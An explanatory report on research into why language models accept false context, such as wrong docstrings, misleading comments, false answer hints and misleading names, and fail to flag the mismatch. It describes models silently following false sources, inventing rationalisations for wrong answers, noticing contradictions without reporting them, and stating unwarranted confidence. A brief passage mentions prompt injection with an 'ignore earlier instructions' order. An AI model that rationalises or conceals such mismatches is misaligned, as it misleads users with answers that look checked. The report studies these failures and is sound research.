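# Why language models accept false context as true and explain it away instead of flagging the mismatch

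## What it means for a model to accept false context

A language model bases its answers on supplied context, which is the text that people and programs give it: the user's request, documents, code, instruction files and the results of any tools it has called. Parts of this context are often wrong. A model accepts false context when it relies on a wrong part as if it were true. It may do this without comment, invent a reason why the wrong statement is right, or point out the problem and rely on the statement anyway. Much of the research uses computer code because anyone can run a program to see what it does.

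Take a short function for a web shop, in the programming language Python:

```python
def price(total):
    """Applies a 10% discount to orders over 100."""
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a description that programmers put at the top of a function for other people to read. It has no effect on what the function computes. Here the docstring and the code disagree only about an order of exactly 100, which "over 100" excludes and `>=` ("greater than or equal to") includes. A user now asks a model what an order of exactly 100 costs. The function returns 90, but the docstring implies that the price is 100.

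If the model answers 100 and adds nothing, the obvious explanation is that it missed the conflict and took the docstring for an accurate summary of the code.

A second model also answers 100, but explains that the discount covers only the part of an order above 100, which in this case is zero. But the function applies the discount to the whole total. This is rationalisation, an explanation that makes a false statement appear to fit the evidence against it. It is arguably worse for the user than the wrong number alone, because it looks like the result of a check.

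A third model warns that the docstring and the comparison disagree about an order of exactly 100, but still answers 100, reasoning that the docstring records the shop's rule. A fourth gives the same warning, works through the function with a total of 100, gets 90, and suggests checking which price the shop wants.

That last suggestion matters because the function shows what the shop charges today, but not what the shop meant to charge. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *DocPrism*, argue that such a contradiction probably means there is an error somewhere, and that nobody can tell from the function alone whether the error is in the code or in its documentation. Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026), in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, likewise treat no source as automatically authoritative, because documentation can be out of date and code can be faulty.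 So deferring to a docstring is not always a mistake. If the user had asked what an order of 100 *should* cost, 100 would be a defensible answer.

### Detecting, flagging, source choice and action

The answers differ at four steps. Detecting means registering the mismatch, here the contradiction between the docstring and the code. Flagging means telling the user about it. Source choice means deciding whether to rely on the docstring or the code. Action is what the model does next. Here it quotes a price, but a model with access to the shop's files might also rewrite the function.

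| Answer | Detecting | Flagging | Source choice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no remark | unknown | no | docstring | quotes a wrong price |
| 100, with an invented rule | unknown | no | docstring | quotes a wrong price and defends it |
| 100, with a warning | yes | yes | docstring | quotes a wrong price that the user can question |
| 90, with a warning | yes | yes | code | quotes the right price and asks what the shop intended |

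The word "unknown" is needed because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model detected the conflict. A model that answers 100 without comment may have detected it without reporting it. A bare "90" is no more informative, because a model that ignores every docstring would get this question right without detecting the conflict, and would get others wrong when the code was at fault. Ulfat and colleagues make this point about software assistants in general, so their experiment has models report separately whether the sources conflict, where the fault lies and which source they would rank as most reliable.

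A model can detect a contradiction when asked to look for one, yet fail to flag it when solving a problem. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, took tax cases with known answers and added a sentence that contradicted one already there. In one case, Alice and Bob "file separately in 2017", and the added sentence has them filing jointly that year. The models had to return either a dollar amount or a null value if the facts did not settle the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the correct tax for the original case, as if the added sentence were not there. When the researchers gave it the same text and asked only whether the facts were consistent, it identified the contradiction.

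The pattern held across 108 contradictory cases. The four models that were accurate on ordinary cases declined to answer 0% to 15% of the contradictory ones, and on 63% to 76% they gave the answer to the unaltered case. When asked to check the cases instead of solving them, the same models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions and reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of unaltered cases. The comparison is limited because the solving task allowed no remark alongside the number, so a model could not give both an answer and a warning.

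Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, did give models room to point out a conflict, and found a similar gap with conflicting instructions rather than conflicting facts. They told five small and mid-sized models to adopt two opposed roles at once, such as a buyer and a seller, without saying which took priority. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied together, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of answers. In ordinary tasks, they stated it in 22% of answers, hinted at some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in the rest. Lee and colleagues scored acknowledgement separately from how each answer resolved the conflict, since an answer can acknowledge the conflict and still favor one role.

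A model that flags a conflict may still rely on the false source. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied coding agents, programs that let a model read and edit a project's files. They found that one agent reported the conflict between an outdated instruction file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

A correct answer to a direct question shows that a model can detect a mismatch, but not that it detected the mismatch earlier, while computing a tax bill. Sadowski and Chudziak did not record the models' working and leave the question open. To investigate it further, researchers examine what happens inside the model.

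### What happens inside the model

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the longest sequence it can process at once. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sequence starts with Anthropic's instructions, followed by the project's instruction file and the user's task. It then grows as the agent opens files, whose contents are added as tool output, the term for anything a tool returns. The discount function and its docstring would arrive in the same piece of tool output, with nothing to mark one as more reliable than the other.

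The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of processing stages called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, giving some tokens more weight than others. For the discount question, researchers can measure how much weight the final position, from which the model starts its answer, gives to the docstring and how much it gives to the `>=`.

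In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how improbable the words of false claims were to a model in two settings. The model corrected the claims when they were presented alone but went along with them when they were part of a routine task. The measurements in the two settings had a correlation of 0.96, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error in both. This is better evidence than the answer to a later direct question because it is measured during the task. It is not conclusive, because a sentence can also be improbable when its wording is rare, and the correlation does not separate rare wording from falsehood. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports a comparable "latent awareness" of contradictions between supplied passages, in models that often resolved those contradictions badly.

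Correlations leave open whether an internal signal does anything. For that, researchers use an activation direction: a vector that tracks some property in the model's internal state, and that they can add or remove to test its effect. Chen and colleagues built theirs by subtraction. For each of *N* claims they recorded the model's vector *h* at the last token of the input, once with the claim alone, which the model corrected, and once with the claim inside a task, where it complied. The direction *d* is the average difference:

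*d* = (1/*N*) Σ [ *h*(claim alone) − *h*(claim inside a task) ]

They then scaled *d* to length one and added a multiple of it to the model's state at a middle layer while the model was writing. The model corrected more of the false claims, so the direction influences the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

Developers train reasoning models to write out extended working before they answer. Ordinary models do this only when a user asks them to, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The four accurate models in the tax experiment were all reasoning models, yet they kept calculating through most of the contradictions without flagging them. This is unexpected, because a model that writes down "100 >= 100 is true" has nearly answered the discount question. Models can also rationalise in their written working. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) put misleading comments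 into programs and asked models what the programs would output. The paper's final version attributes the errors that survive step-by-step working to distraction and rationalisation.

### Three kinds of mismatch

In the discount example, two supplied sources conflict, so the model can find the conflict from the context alone. In other cases, the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. For example, a retrieved note might give the boiling point of water at sea level as 50 °C. No other document contradicts the note, so the model has only its training to check it against.

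The right response is harder to define when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause of such conflicts. The world changes after training ends, and the newer document is correct. A model that always preferred its training would reject accurate news about those changes. Trusting the context is often right in these cases, but not when a docstring is contradicted by the code below it.

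In the remaining kind, the request itself rests on a false premise, meaning that it takes an untrue statement for granted. A user might ask for a museum caption explaining why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. As with the boiling point, only what the model learned in training contradicts the claim, but here the task depends on the claim. Flagging the error therefore means partly declining the request, or at least interrupting it.

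Researchers more often use a classification from a 2024 survey, which *MillStone* (2025) summarises. It separates conflicts between context and training, conflicts between pieces of context, and conflicts within what a model learned, where rewording a question changes the answer. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the same scheme. The third kind falls outside this report's subject because it involves no false text from outside the model. False premises in requests should have their own category because they come with pressure to carry out the request, which is absent when a model merely reads a wrong note.

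Accepting false context resembles hallucination. But hallucination usually means that a model produces false information unprompted, while here the false information is in the input. The two can overlap. The model made up the rule about "the part above 100", though the docstring triggered it.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The discount example doesn't fit this definition because nobody in it has expressed a view for the model to agree with. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for false premises, attributing the pressure to accept them to the routine framing of a task rather than to a user's wish for agreement.

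In prompt injection, an attacker plants a command in a web page or file, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Developers train models to give text from tools less authority than instructions so that such commands fail. The discount docstring, by contrast, is an ordinary description that happens to be wrong. It contains no command, and its author probably meant well.

### How often documentation is wrong

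Honest errors of this sort are common even in good software. For *DocPrism*, Xu and colleagues sampled 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular, actively maintained open-source projects in four programming languages. A detection tool built on a language model flagged 337 of the functions as suspicious. The researchers read those by hand and confirmed a contradiction in 211, or 11% of the sample. The share ranged from 8% in C++ to 12% in Python.

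They call 11% a conservative lower bound because nobody examined the functions that the tool passed over. However, the count depends on human judgement. One person labelled most of the functions, although two people who independently labelled 200 of them agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Xu and colleagues also used a strict definition. They counted a *direct mismatch*, where documentation and code contradict each other, and an *over-promise*, where the documentation describes behaviour that the code lacks. They excluded the *under-promise*, where the code does something the documentation omits, because documentation is naturally shorter than code. One direct mismatch, from a TypeScript project called Hoppscotch, resembles the discount example. The documentation describes a function that returns the highest index plus one, but the code returns only the highest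 index.

Some errors were there from the start. In a widely used Java library, the Javadoc for one function described its text matching as "case insensitive", but the code distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, suspect that someone copied the phrase from a neighbouring function. The correction changed a single word. The comparison that proves the Javadoc wrong happens several function calls deeper, so a reader who sees only this function lacks the decisive evidence.

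Other documentation is stale, meaning it was correct until the code changed. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (2019), Wen, Nagy and colleagues traced how this happens through the full history of 1,500 Java projects, about 3.3 million recorded changes. Only 13% to 20% of code changes came with a change to the related comments. The researchers warn against treating the other 80% or so as errors, since many edits don't affect whether a comment is true. But a comment can become outdated whenever the code changes without it, and this doesn't break the program.

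Ordinary code changes can create false context. A developer on the Alluxio project renamed a variable from `mIn` to `mStream` but left the old name in a comment, where it stayed for 20 days. In bitcoinj, a developer corrected a misspelt setting that had kept connection timeouts from working, but left the misspelling in a usage example in a comment. The developers of Apache Cordova restructured a class in 2012 but didn't update its Javadoc until a year later. Any person or model reading those files in the meantime was working from comments that no longer matched the code.

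## Misleading comments when a model predicts what code will do

Researchers can test how a wrong comment affects a model by asking the model what a piece of code returns, then running the code to check. This task, called output prediction, has one right answer regardless of what the programmer intended, which was open to doubt in the discount example.

Macke and Doyle (2024), in *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, found that incorrect documentation greatly hindered a model's understanding of code, while incomplete or missing documentation made no significant difference. This suggests that the false documentation itself misled the models, rather than that they needed accurate documentation to understand the code.

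### How CodeCrash works

CodeCrash, the 2025 benchmark by Lam and colleagues, examines this on a larger scale, with 1,279 questions and 17 models. In each output-prediction question, the model is given a Python function and an input and must predict the return value. 800 questions come from CRUXEval, a set of short functions that a language model wrote, and 479 come from LiveCodeBench, whose functions are solutions that people submitted to the programming-practice site LeetCode. The LiveCodeBench functions are more complex and have descriptive names, whereas the CRUXEval functions are named `f`.

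This function is from LiveCodeBench, with the variables renamed:

```python
def minimumCost(text):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[k - 1] != text[k]:
            total += min(k, len(text) - k)
    return total
```

Given the string `'0011'`, the function returns 2. The characters change once, in the middle, and the function adds the distance from that point to the nearer end of the string. Here both ends are 2 characters away.

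The researchers removed any existing comments, altered the code in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, and ran the altered program to make sure that it still worked. One alteration adds false comments beside assignments, loops, conditions, return statements and other parts of the function. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote candidates, and the researchers kept those that were generic and plainly contradicted the code. An example that they gave GPT-4o would look like this in the function above:

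```python
    total = 0  # The total variable is initialized but never populated.
```

Three lines further down, the function adds to `total`, so anyone who reads on can see that the comment is false.

Another alteration puts the same kind of message into a print statement:

```python
    print("The total variable is initialized but never populated.")
```

Python runs this line and displays the message, but the function still returns 2. Comparing the two versions shows whether models are misled by comments in particular or by false sentences wherever they appear.

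A false hint goes further and supplies a complete answer:

```python
    return total  # The return value is 3
```

GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer for each question, and the researchers checked that the answer was wrong. A false comment misdescribes one step of the calculation, whereas a hint lets the model skip the calculation.

Lam and colleagues also changed the code without adding any false statements. They replaced names with placeholders such as `Var_1`, rewrote simple conditions in roundabout ways, and inserted code that never runs. This helps separate the effect of false text from that of clutter.

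The 17 models answered the questions both directly, without any working, and with chain-of-thought prompting. CodeCrash scores the percentage of questions a model gets right, so it measures whether the model follows the code or the comment, but not whether it flags the mismatch. A model that points out a false comment and then gives the right output scores the same as one that ignores the comment.

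### How much accuracy fell

In the final version of the paper, Lam and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% when models answered directly and 13.8% when they worked step by step. Both figures are relative to the model's accuracy on the unaltered code, so a model that normally gets 60 questions in 100 right would get about 46 right when answering directly.

The two percentages also start from different levels, because models do much better at the task when they work step by step. In an earlier version of the paper, which gives results for each model, GPT-4o got 69% of the unaltered questions right when it answered directly and 92% when it wrote out its working.

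The averages include the rearranged code, which contains no false text. The earlier version, whose figures differ a little from the final ones, separates the four manipulations:

| Manipulation | Average relative drop, direct answer | Average relative drop, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 24% | 15% |
| False print statements | 24% | 20% |
| False hint about the answer | 20% | 6% |
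| Rearranged code, no false text | 25% | 15% |

Leaving out the rearranged code would barely change the direct average, which would be about 22% for the three kinds of false text. But if clutter alone can do as much damage as the last row suggests, some of the harm from false comments may come from the clutter they add rather than from what they state. The closest comparison is code that never runs, which adds material to read but makes no claims. On its own, it lowered models' scores by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 13 for false comments. So the falsehood probably matters, though the same number of *true* comments would have been a better control, and CodeCrash doesn't include that.

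Models also differed in whether false comments or false hints misled them more. In the earlier version's results for direct answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9% of its accuracy to false comments and 25% to false hints, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 36% to comments and 12% to hints.

Hints reduced accuracy more on harder code, by an average of 7 percentage points on CRUXEval and 18 on LiveCodeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32 points on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues infer that models rely on hints most when they can't reliably do the calculation themselves. This would also explain why step-by-step reasoning helped so much with hints, since a model that can work out the answer relies less on a hint. Step-by-step reasoning helped much less with print statements, because models treated the messages as part of the program and used them in their reasoning.

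The researchers then told three of the models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. This hardly helped when the models answered without step-by-step working. False comments lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on LiveCodeBench from 68% to 40%, and the instruction raised it only to 42%. GPT-4o scored 46% with or without the instruction. The instruction helped more when DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its working, raising its score from 70% to 82%, still below the 92% it scored on the unaltered code.

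This counts against the explanation that the models relied on the comments because they assumed the user wanted them to, since the user had asked them not to. The comments remain in the input despite the instruction, and a model that answers immediately has little opportunity to set them aside.

### Words as a shortcut past the code

Lam and colleagues describe reliance on comments and hints as a shortcut. A model can follow the program line by line, or it can guess the result from nearby words. Guessing is quicker, and the words are usually a good guide in ordinary code.

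Some evidence for this comes from input prediction, a task in which the model sees what a function returned and has to find an input that would produce it. Many inputs may be correct. Lam and colleagues found that false comments *raised* the average score on this task by 4% when models answered directly.

In one case, false comments led GPT-4o to a correct answer. The function applied a series of rules to a piece of text: `@` reversed the text, `~` capitalised it, and any other character removed itself from the end of the text if it was there. The model had to find an input for which the function returned `HI~`. On the unaltered code, GPT-4o chose rules that capitalised `hi~` and then reversed it, which gives `~IH`. With false comments in the code, it noted that, according to the comments, most of the operations didn't affect the result, so it looked for rules that would leave the text unchanged.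 Its answer was right because the comments happened to lead it to an input that the code did leave unchanged.

The length of the models' reasoning is also consistent with a shortcut. As the researchers put false comments in more of the available places, Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote less when working step by step, dropping from an average of 295 tokens to 275, and its accuracy fell. Lam and colleagues conclude that it was settling on answers before it had analysed the code properly. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote more, rising from 1,391 tokens to 1,814, as it tried to resolve the contradictions.

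### Rationalisation in the models' working

A drop in accuracy doesn't show how false text led to the wrong answer, because a model that copied the hint gets the same score as one that lost its place in a loop. Lam and colleagues therefore read examples of the models' written reasoning, although studies of other tasks give reason to doubt that such reasoning reflects the real cause of an answer.

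Lam and colleagues distinguish rationalisation from distraction, in which an inserted sentence pulls the model away from the calculation. They annotated one example of Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning that shows both. Inserted text distracts the model at two points, and the model then rationalises by forcing its explanation to agree with the hint.

Rationalisation is easier to follow in an example from QwQ-32B, because this model had already found the right answer. The function looks for a number in a list that has a smaller number somewhere to its left and another somewhere to its right. It adds the three together and returns the lowest total that it can find, or −1 if there is no such trio. With some variables renamed, its last lines are:

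```python
    for i in range(1, n - 1):
        if left < nums[i] > right[i]:
            lowest = min(lowest, left + nums[i] + right[i])
        left = min(left, nums[i])
    return lowest if lowest < math.inf else -1
    # The return value is 12
```

Here `left` is the smallest number to the left of the current position, and `right[i]` is the smallest to its right. The numbers in the input, `[6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5]`, fall and then rise, so none of them has a smaller number on both sides. The function therefore returns −1, and the comment is false.

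Lam and colleagues divided QwQ-32B's reasoning into six stages. The model first worked through both of the function's loops and correctly arrived at −1. It then repeated the second loop as a check and got −1 again. It had not yet mentioned the comment.

In the third stage, the model mentioned the 12, expressed uncertainty, and went through the code several more times, getting the same result each time. In the fourth, it analyzed the condition `left < nums[i] > right[i]` and traced the loop again, still getting −1.

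The model then stopped working out what the code returned and started looking for a way to get 12. It went through combinations of numbers that add up to 12 and gave 3, 4 and 5, which are in the input, as the reason the output *should* be 12. But those numbers don't satisfy the condition in the code, and the model's own repeated checks had already implied this.

It didn't settle on 12 either. In the last stage, it wrote "I'm confused" and then produced "Hmm" over 12,000 times, until the researchers' program cut it off after more than 32,000 tokens. The researchers also counted words such as "hmm", "wait" and "perhaps" in its reasoning before the collapse. The running total followed a quadratic curve almost exactly, so these words came at a steadily increasing rate.

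The tax experiment left open whether models detect a contradiction while they are calculating, but in this case QwQ-32B's written working shows that the model detected one. Every pass through the code gave −1, which was strong evidence that the comment was wrong, but the model never drew that conclusion. Lam and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's incompatible aims of justifying the hint and holding to its own calculation.

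The collapse happened on only 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions with false hints, and only with QwQ-32B. Overall, hints lowered that model's accuracy by just 1 percentage point. A false hint can set off this kind of failure, but four cases are little evidence of how common it is in other models.

### What longer reasoning changed

Besides the 17 ordinary models, Lam and colleagues tested three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. All three answered more than 90% of the unaltered questions correctly and coped well with false print statements and rearranged code, but they had more trouble with misleading comments. The researchers suggest that these models had learned to ignore printed messages but still treated comments as authoritative.

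False hints increased token use even when the answers were right. Lam and colleagues report that plausible but incorrect hints made the reasoning models use two to three times as many tokens. In the earlier version's results, DeepSeek-R1 went from an average of 906 tokens to 2,597 on LiveCodeBench and lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. For a user who saw only its answers, a longer wait and a larger bill would be the only signs that the comments were wrong.

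More reasoning didn't always make models better at resisting false comments. Users could set how much reasoning OpenAI's o3-mini did on a question. On LiveCodeBench, false hints lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points at the low setting and 28 at the high setting, where its reasoning was about eleven times as long. Lam and colleagues ran each reasoning model only once per question, so the size of that difference is uncertain. But the high setting also did worse on CRUXEval. At that setting, o3-mini had answered every unaltered LiveCodeBench question correctly, so it was able to do the calculations it got wrong when a false comment was added.

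### Misleading names

Comments are not the only words in a program. Programmers also choose names for functions and variables, and a computer ignores their meaning just as it ignores comments. The discount function would work exactly as before with these names:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    if word >= 100:
        return word * 0.9
    return word
```

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Face/Off to test how models respond to such changes. They gave models versions of the same code with its original names, similar names, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or names from an unrelated piece of code. The logic was the same in every version.

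The study extends the finding to other tasks and another kind of misleading text, but it can't show how much the models of late 2026 still rely on words. Although it appeared in September 2026, the large models in its main experiments (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) were no newer than those in CodeCrash.

CodeCrash gives some reason to expect improvement. In its earlier version, the average loss for Meta's Llama 3.1 models shrank from 23% to 20% to 16% as the models got larger, and the newer Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as the largest. However, the reasoning models that went ahead with calculations despite contradictory tax facts in 2026 were more recent than any of these, so newer models aren't immune to false context in general.

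In one of the Face/Off tasks, models judged whether a short description matched a function. Llama 3 70B was right 94% of the time with the original names, 88% with placeholders and 71% with misleading names. In most of the additional errors, the model rejected a correct description. These rejections are not entirely unreasonable. The name `count_vowels` in the function above does conflict with the description "applies a discount to large orders", so a person might also say that the description doesn't match the function.

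Shen and colleagues therefore ran a version in which this defence is harder to make. The model had to choose between two descriptions, one of what the code did and one of the unrelated code the names came from. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
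| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

Three of the four models did as well, or almost as well, with placeholders as with the original names, so they could identify the right description from the logic alone. But when the names were misleading, they chose the description that fitted the names in about a quarter of cases. Macke and Doyle had found the same pattern with documentation, where incorrect text did harm but missing text did almost none.

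The names also influenced what models wrote. Their summaries of code with misleading names moved towards the description of the unrelated code, though they remained closer to the correct one. When models completed partly written functions, misleading names reduced the share that passed the researchers' tests by 17% to 34%, relative to the original names. Placeholders did much less harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's pass rate rose slightly with them, from 86% to 89%. Shen and colleagues tried to weaken the effect of names with different prompts and with additional training, but it persisted.

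They also found a task in which misleading names made almost no difference. Models had to work out what type of data a variable held, such as a number or a list, when the surrounding code was enough to determine it. The researchers selected 317 variables from 217 projects, removed comments and annotations that revealed the type, and renamed each variable to suggest the wrong type. For example, a variable holding a list might get a name that programmers normally use for a number.

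Accuracy stayed within about 3 percentage points of its level with the original names, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini got 83% right with the original names and 85% with the misleading ones. So even models of that generation didn't always follow words over logic. When the evidence was close by and easy to read, they generally used it. The manipulation was also milder, though, since the researchers changed only one name in each piece of code.

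## Documentation and implementation that contradict each other

CodeCrash scored only whether models got the answer right. Ulfat and colleagues tested whether models detect contradictions, using a method called TRACE that gives them documentation and code that may disagree.

Models detected faults in documentation far more often than faults in code, even though either kind makes the documentation and code contradict each other. Models may rely on the documentation without checking the code, or the code faults may have been harder to detect. TRACE only partly separates these explanations.

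### How TRACE works

Ulfat and colleagues took 456 Java methods (functions) from 25 software projects. Each method came bundled with its Javadoc, the structured comment that programmers write above a method. A Javadoc usually contains a description and an `@return` line, which states what the method gives back.

The researchers then damaged the bundles in controlled ways. Some versions lost the description, the `@return` line or both. Others had a false statement in the Javadoc or a bug in the code. In a further set, the researchers changed the Javadoc, the code or both so that the two contradicted each other. A language model wrote the faults, and the researchers kept versions that looked natural and still compiled.

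Each fault was heavy, normal or subtle. Suppose the documentation of the discount function correctly described a discount on "orders of 100 or more". A heavy fault might change the discount to a surcharge. A subtle one might change the wording to "orders over 100", which is wrong only for orders of exactly 100.

The study tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It collected 22,339 valid responses, or about seven per method from each model. Except for GPT-4o, these models are newer than those in CodeCrash, but by December 2026 all three American companies had newer leading models.

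The prompt didn't reveal which source, if any, the researchers had altered. It also told the models to treat neither the documentation nor the code as authoritative. Without that instruction, a model's answers would partly reflect a guess about which source the user trusted.

### Subtracting false alarms

A model could catch every fault by reporting a conflict in every bundle, so Ulfat and colleagues also ran the models on unaltered bundles, where any reported conflict counts as a false alarm. They subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate to get a net gain, which is zero if a model reports conflicts equally often with and without a fault. GPT-5.2 reported a conflict in 87.5% of bundles with a documentation fault and 11% of unaltered ones, a net gain of 76.5 percentage points.

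The subtraction matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose results depend heavily on what counts as a report. The strict criterion required the response to flag an explicit inconsistency between the Javadoc and the code, while the loose one required only a sign of conflict in any of three parts of the response.

| Model and criterion | Type of fault | Reports on faulty bundles | Reports on unaltered bundles | Net gain |
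|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, strict | Documentation fault | 87.5% | 11% | 76.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | Contradiction | 78.1% | 15.1% | 63.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, loose | Contradiction | 98.5% | 78.9% | 19.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, strict | Contradiction | 91.2% | 39% | 52 points |
| GPT-4o, strict | Contradiction | 49.6% | 6% | 44 points |

Under the loose criterion, Opus caught almost every contradiction, but it also flagged nearly four in five unaltered methods. Sonnet detected 42 percentage points more of the contradictions than GPT-4o did, but its lead shrank to about 9 points after subtracting false alarms.

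False alarms would matter even more in a real project, where most documentation is accurate. Suppose 110 of 1,000 functions contain a contradiction, in line with the 11% that Xu and colleagues confirmed in popular projects. At its strict rates, Opus would flag 86 of those 110, along with 134 of the 890 sound functions. At its loose rates, it would flag 108 of the contradictory functions and 702 of the sound ones. These numbers are only a rough guide, because planted contradictions may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

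Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since the unaltered methods came from real projects and a few could have contained errors that nobody planted. But a rate as high as 39% is hard to explain that way, and models also report problems that aren't there in similar tasks. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models finding fault with correct code when they judge it against written requirements, and more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

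### The gap between documentation faults and code faults

With false alarms subtracted, documentation faults raised detection by 54.8 to 76.5 points, depending on the model, while code faults raised it by 14.0 to 42.5 points.

When the researchers changed only the Javadoc, or both the Javadoc and the code, models detected the contradiction about as often as they detected ordinary documentation faults. When only the code changed and the Javadoc remained correct and plausible, the detection rate was 21 to 43 points lower than when both changed. All seven models showed this drop under every method the researchers tried for counting reports.

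The models also rated the quality of each source and of the whole bundle, and these ratings show the same pattern. When the researchers deleted both the description and the `@return` line, the Javadoc's rating fell by 0.30 to 0.46, while the code's changed by less than 0.02. (The average overall rating of an unaltered bundle was between 0.56 and 0.71.) So the models could confine their criticism to the damaged source. The overall rating also depended on how severe the fault was, but much less for code. Ratings for subtle and heavy faults differed by 0.15 to 0.25 when the fault was in the documentation and by 0.05 to 0.12 when it was in the code.

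Ulfat and colleagues argue that the weak spot covers the most common inconsistency in practice, because developers often change code without updating its documentation. The comparison is reasonable in that the text can look the same whether the documentation is stale or the code is buggy. But a planted bug makes the code worse, while developers usually change code for a reason and may add new names or tests that hint at it. Models could therefore detect naturally stale documentation at a different rate.

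### Which source the models ranked lower

After looking for conflicts, the models ranked the sources by reliability. Ulfat and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with the known location of each fault. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite orders, scaled so that 1 is full agreement, 0 is no relation and −1 is complete reversal. Here a positive value means that the model tended to rank the faulty source as less reliable.

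The researchers used a version of tau that adjusts for ties. Its maximum here is below 1 because their own ordering has only two levels, faulty and sound. A model that ranked four sources and always put the single faulty one last would score 0.71.

Sonnet and Opus, which scored 0.33 and 0.30 on documentation faults, were the only models that had a meaningful tendency to rank the faulty Javadoc lower. No model scored above 0.10 on code faults. Scores for heavy documentation faults ranged from 0.08 to 0.63, while scores for subtle ones were close to zero or negative.

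GPT-5.2 had the largest net gain in detecting documentation faults but still didn't reliably rank the faulty documentation lower. Like the coding agent that reported an outdated instruction file and then followed it, GPT-5.2 could detect a problem without changing which source it relied on.

These rankings are partly defensible. The researchers knew which source was faulty because they had altered it, but, as with the discount function, a model often couldn't tell from the text. A model that reported the conflict without ranking either source lower would be following the blind prompt quite faithfully. This can't fully explain the rankings, though, because Sonnet and Opus ranked faulty documentation lower but hardly ever did the same for faulty code.

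### Confidence did not reveal the misses

Missed contradictions would be tolerable if models expressed less confidence when they missed one, because a team could then send the low-confidence answers to a person. Ulfat and colleagues checked for this difference in confidence by comparing what models stated when they detected a contradiction and when they missed one.

Only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale reported meaningfully higher confidence when it caught the contradiction than when it missed it, with an average difference of 0.73. For the other six models, stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the contradiction. The researchers advise against using stated confidence as an automatic filter without first recalibrating it for the particular model.

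Even DeepSeek's result is less useful than it looks, because it compares answers that reported a conflict with answers that didn't, using only bundles that contained a contradiction. A user looking for missed conflicts has to pick them out from all the answers that report none, most of which may be correct. The model's confidence would help with this only if it were lower for missed conflicts than for methods that really are sound.

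Models are overconfident on other tasks too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks. Programmers can't be relied on to catch the models' mistakes either, since *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that incomplete comments could make programmers more confident without making them more accurate.

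### Two different failures

GPT-4o and Opus both did relatively poorly at detecting contradictions under the strict criterion, but for different reasons. The detection rates at each strength, before subtracting false alarms, show the difference:

| Model | Heavy | Normal | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 92% | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 83% | 75% |
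| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 41% | 32% |

GPT-5.2 and Grok both detected 68% of the subtle contradictions. Each strength of contradiction covered a different third of the methods (152), so the columns differ in methods as well as faults. That may explain some of the small differences, but it can hardly explain a fall from 76% to 32%.

GPT-4o's drop on subtle contradictions suggests that it relied on obvious clues. A heavy contradiction often shows in the wording, as when the Javadoc mentions a discount and the code adds a charge. To find a subtle one, a model has to work out what the code does with particular inputs, and GPT-4o mostly didn't do this.

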